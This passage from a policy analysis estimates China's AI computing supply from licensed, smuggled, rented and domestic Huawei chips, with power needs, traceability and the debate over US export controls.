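The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. In October, resellers in mainland China were offering eight-chip H200 servers for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was a little under $40,000 per chip. If Nvidia charged about that much, its $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 60,000 chips, and 600,000 would have cost over $20 billion. The figure could still be right if Nvidia shipped far more in earlier quarters, or if it includes chips that distributors bought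 for other markets.

If the figure is correct, Beijing is holding back chips with two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Its import policy would then increase the footprint of Chinese clusters this year more than the American limit on H200 sales does.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that complies with the export rules. Reuters doesn't give the card's speed, but if its TPP is below 4,800, it has at most 30% of the H100's rated speed, and the whole order would add no more than about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Such cards usually lack the fast links that large training runs need, so they would mainly be used for inference, which could free other chips for training.

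### Four sources of computing power

A Chinese developer can buy licensed chips, buy smuggled ones, rent chips abroad or use domestic ones. The table shows how much power each option needs for the reference run and what records it leaves.

| Source | Typical chip | IT power, 16-bit | IT power, 8-bit | Records and traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | H200 | 47 MW | 24 MW | US export licence, laboratory test, Chinese import permit |
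| Smuggled | B200 or GB200 | 27–29 MW | 13–15 MW | Nvidia's sale to the first buyer, customs data |
| Rented abroad | GB200 | 27 MW | 13 MW | The host's customer and payment records, export licence |
| Domestic | Ascend 910C | 62 MW | no support | Huawei's sales records |

Rented chips are the easiest to trace, because a foreign company runs the data center and knows its customer. Licensed chips are the next easiest. Smuggled chips are the hardest, because Nvidia's records identify only the first buyer, often a company in Southeast Asia, and an investigator has to find out where the chips went from there.

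Location checks could help establish where chips are. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, which includes the trip both ways, proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays. An operator could also disconnect a covert cluster, and the check would then show that the chips were missing but not where they were.

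Sales records and location checks don't help a foreign government find Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei has no reason to share its records or build in a check that the government could use. A registry based on US export licences and Nvidia's sales would therefore miss every cluster in China built with domestic chips.

A registry that left out Huawei's Ascend chips would still cover over 96% of the computing capacity that Huawei and Nvidia are expected to produce in 2026, but the missing chips could carry out 26 reference runs at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

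Outsiders also can't estimate the size of the missing part very precisely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, but it could be 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. If Nvidia's output matches the median estimate, 6% would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 500,000 more than the median estimate for Huawei, enough for 15 clusters the size of the one in the reference run.

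The Chinese government can ask Huawei for its sales records and the grid companies for their meter data. If Beijing wanted to enforce an AI agreement on its own companies, an Ascend cluster would be easier to find than one with smuggled Nvidia chips, because it uses more power and its chips come from a domestic seller. A foreign government that suspects the Chinese state itself can't demand those records.

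### How much do smugglers bring in?

How much larger Chinese clusters need to be depends on how well the United States limits chip smuggling. A Chinese developer that smuggles in GB200s can do the reference run on 27 MW, the same as an American developer.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 20 reference clusters. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer and probably higher estimate, reporting that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is 0.8 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the chips are H100s or GB200s and whether the figure includes cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the number at up to 1.5 million GPUs, which implies 1,000 watts per GPU, the rating of a B200 without its server.

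The two estimates are compatible, because Epoch AI's range extends to 1.6 million and covers a period ending a year earlier. Even by the lower estimate, smugglers may already have brought in as much computing capacity as Huawei will produce in all of 2026, and on much more efficient chips.

Customs data provide more direct evidence of smuggling, but for a smaller amount. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. This kind of gap would appear if exporters hid shipments from Malaysian customs and importers declared the servers in China, where owning them is legal.

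Such gaps can also have innocent causes. If a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, China may record Malaysia as its origin while Malaysia records Singapore as its destination. $3.2 billion would also buy only about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each. Even if they were all Nvidia's fast B300s, they would equal about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's median. Either smugglers used several other routes or the median is too high.

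Buyers seem to value the newest chips highly, judging by grey-market prices. Resellers offer Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan. If each holds eight B200s, that is about 1.1 million yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.75 million for the H200 servers. The premium probably reflects the legal risk, Blackwell's lower power use and its FP4 support.

At that price, enough B200s for the reference run would cost about $5.6 billion. Doing the run at 16 bits on Ascend 950s would take 68,000 chips, which would cost around $1.4 billion, excluding servers and networking, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. A company with a limited budget would hesitate to pay that much more for a compact cluster, but a state that badly wanted to hide one might be willing to.

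Smuggled and rented chips together are even more important. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that they make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. US officials also suspect it of smuggling.

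An AI model may contain evidence of the chips used to train it. In November 2026, researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This method could work even if nobody finds the cluster. But it can't show whether the developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which was legal for most of 2026.

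### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use memory from four sources. The last column converts the chips to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's ratings of about 0.79 for the 910C and 0.51 for the 950.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
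| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpile of foreign memory dates from late 2024. Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from this supply. Because roughly a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, this used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 should work. Memory smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

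The smuggling part of this estimate is weak, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, treated unusually high sales as smuggling, and converted the money into gigabytes at $15 each. If smugglers brought in nothing in either year, Huawei would produce about 230,000 fewer chips in 2026, or 160,000 fewer H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on Chinese HBM, mostly from the memory maker CXMT, plus whatever it can smuggle. With Chinese HBM alone, it could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, only slightly more than in 2026. It could also keep making chips with slower memory, like the 950PR.

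### Which training runs does the chip supply limit?

Huawei will make more than enough chips for the reference run, which needs 42,300 910Cs, or 2.8% of all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026. The run's share of their total computing capacity is higher, at 3.8%, because the 910C is faster than most of the other Ascends.

| Training run | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | IT power on 910Cs |
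|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 0.4% | 6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 3.8% | 62 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 38% | 620 MW |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 million | 190% | 3,100 MW |

A 100-day training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, nearly 10^27 FLOP, would take over a third of Huawei's 2026 output. In practice the share would be higher, because the 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor training chip. Without the 950PRs, Huawei's output is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the run would need two thirds of it. With only 910Cs, it would need about 423,000 chips, or roughly 40% of all the 910Cs Huawei will have made by the end of 2026.

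Developers can reuse Ascend chips from earlier years, so a large run is possible. But those chips also have to serve all of China's other users, so a single company is unlikely to get enough of them. The run 50 times larger than the reference run would need almost two years of Ascend production connected in one network. Outsiders could therefore doubt that China could do such a run secretly on Ascends, even if they hadn't found the building.

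Counting chips and looking for large buildings both work best for runs near the frontier and fail for smaller ones. A cluster for 10^25 FLOP would use 0.4% of a year of Huawei's output, and no outside estimate of that output is accurate enough to reveal that so few chips are missing. At about 6 MW, the site would also be too small for satellites to find reliably.

### Power is cheap in China

Patel and colleagues argue in their analysis of the CloudMatrix that electricity isn't scarce in China, so the power penalty hurts Chinese developers less and they can use less efficient chips in larger numbers.

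All the Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026 would draw about 1.7–2.5 GW of IT power, based on the earlier figures for the CloudMatrix and the Atlas 950. China generates around 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, so the whole year's production of chips would add about 0.2% to demand.

The extra electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. If cooling adds 20% at both sites, the CloudMatrix cluster needs about 42 MW more than the GB200 cluster, or 100 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. At an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $6 million, or about $90 million over four years of continuous use. The 42,300 Ascend chips would cost about $850 million at $20,000 each.

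Subsidies further reduce the cost of powering Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers with Chinese chips. An operator that claims the subsidy has to tell the local government which chips it uses, so the operator of a covert cluster would probably have to pay full price.

National totals can hide local shortages, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. A 62 MW site still needs a substation and a grid connection, and a gigawatt site needs far more. The power penalty therefore affects where Chinese developers build, and perhaps how quickly, more than whether they can afford to train.

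### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to the limits on memory and chipmaking equipment. The rush to buy HBM in late 2024 gives an idea of what would happen without the controls. In a few months, Chinese firms bought enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, while Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only 240,000 in 2026. The controls also keep each Chinese cluster larger than an equivalent American one, which makes it slightly easier to find.

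Critics answer that the controls speed up the growth of a chip supply that outsiders can't count. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and their feedback helps Huawei improve them. Epoch AI calls this feedback a real possibility but thinks it has barely begun. In its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for several hundred reference clusters that wouldn't appear in Nvidia's records.

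Looser US rules might not bring many more chips into the records. The H200s in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing would limit imports even if the US allowed them. The controls may be partly why Beijing distrusts American suppliers, but lifting them now wouldn't quickly restore trust.

I think visibility is a better argument for memory and equipment controls than for limits on chip sales. Memory controls reduce the number of chips that outsiders can't count, and equipment controls keep those chips inefficient, so clusters built from them stay large. Limits on sales also keep clusters large, but they push buyers away from chips whose sale leaves a licence and a list of users, and towards chips without those records. They create the market for smuggled chips too, which are hard to trace and make smaller clusters.

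Smuggling deserves at least as much attention as Huawei's production. If the United States lost track of 4% of Nvidia's output for 2026, the missing chips would have as much computing capacity as all the Ascend chips Huawei makes that year, and would need less than half the power.

The new rule on remote access involves a similar trade-off. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the existing limits. But those data centers were the most visible source of computing power that Chinese developers had. Replacing 100 MW of rented GB200s with CloudMatrix systems would take about 230 MW and 14% of Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei can't replace much rented capacity at that rate, so developers who lose access will have to train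 less, apply for licences or turn to smugglers.
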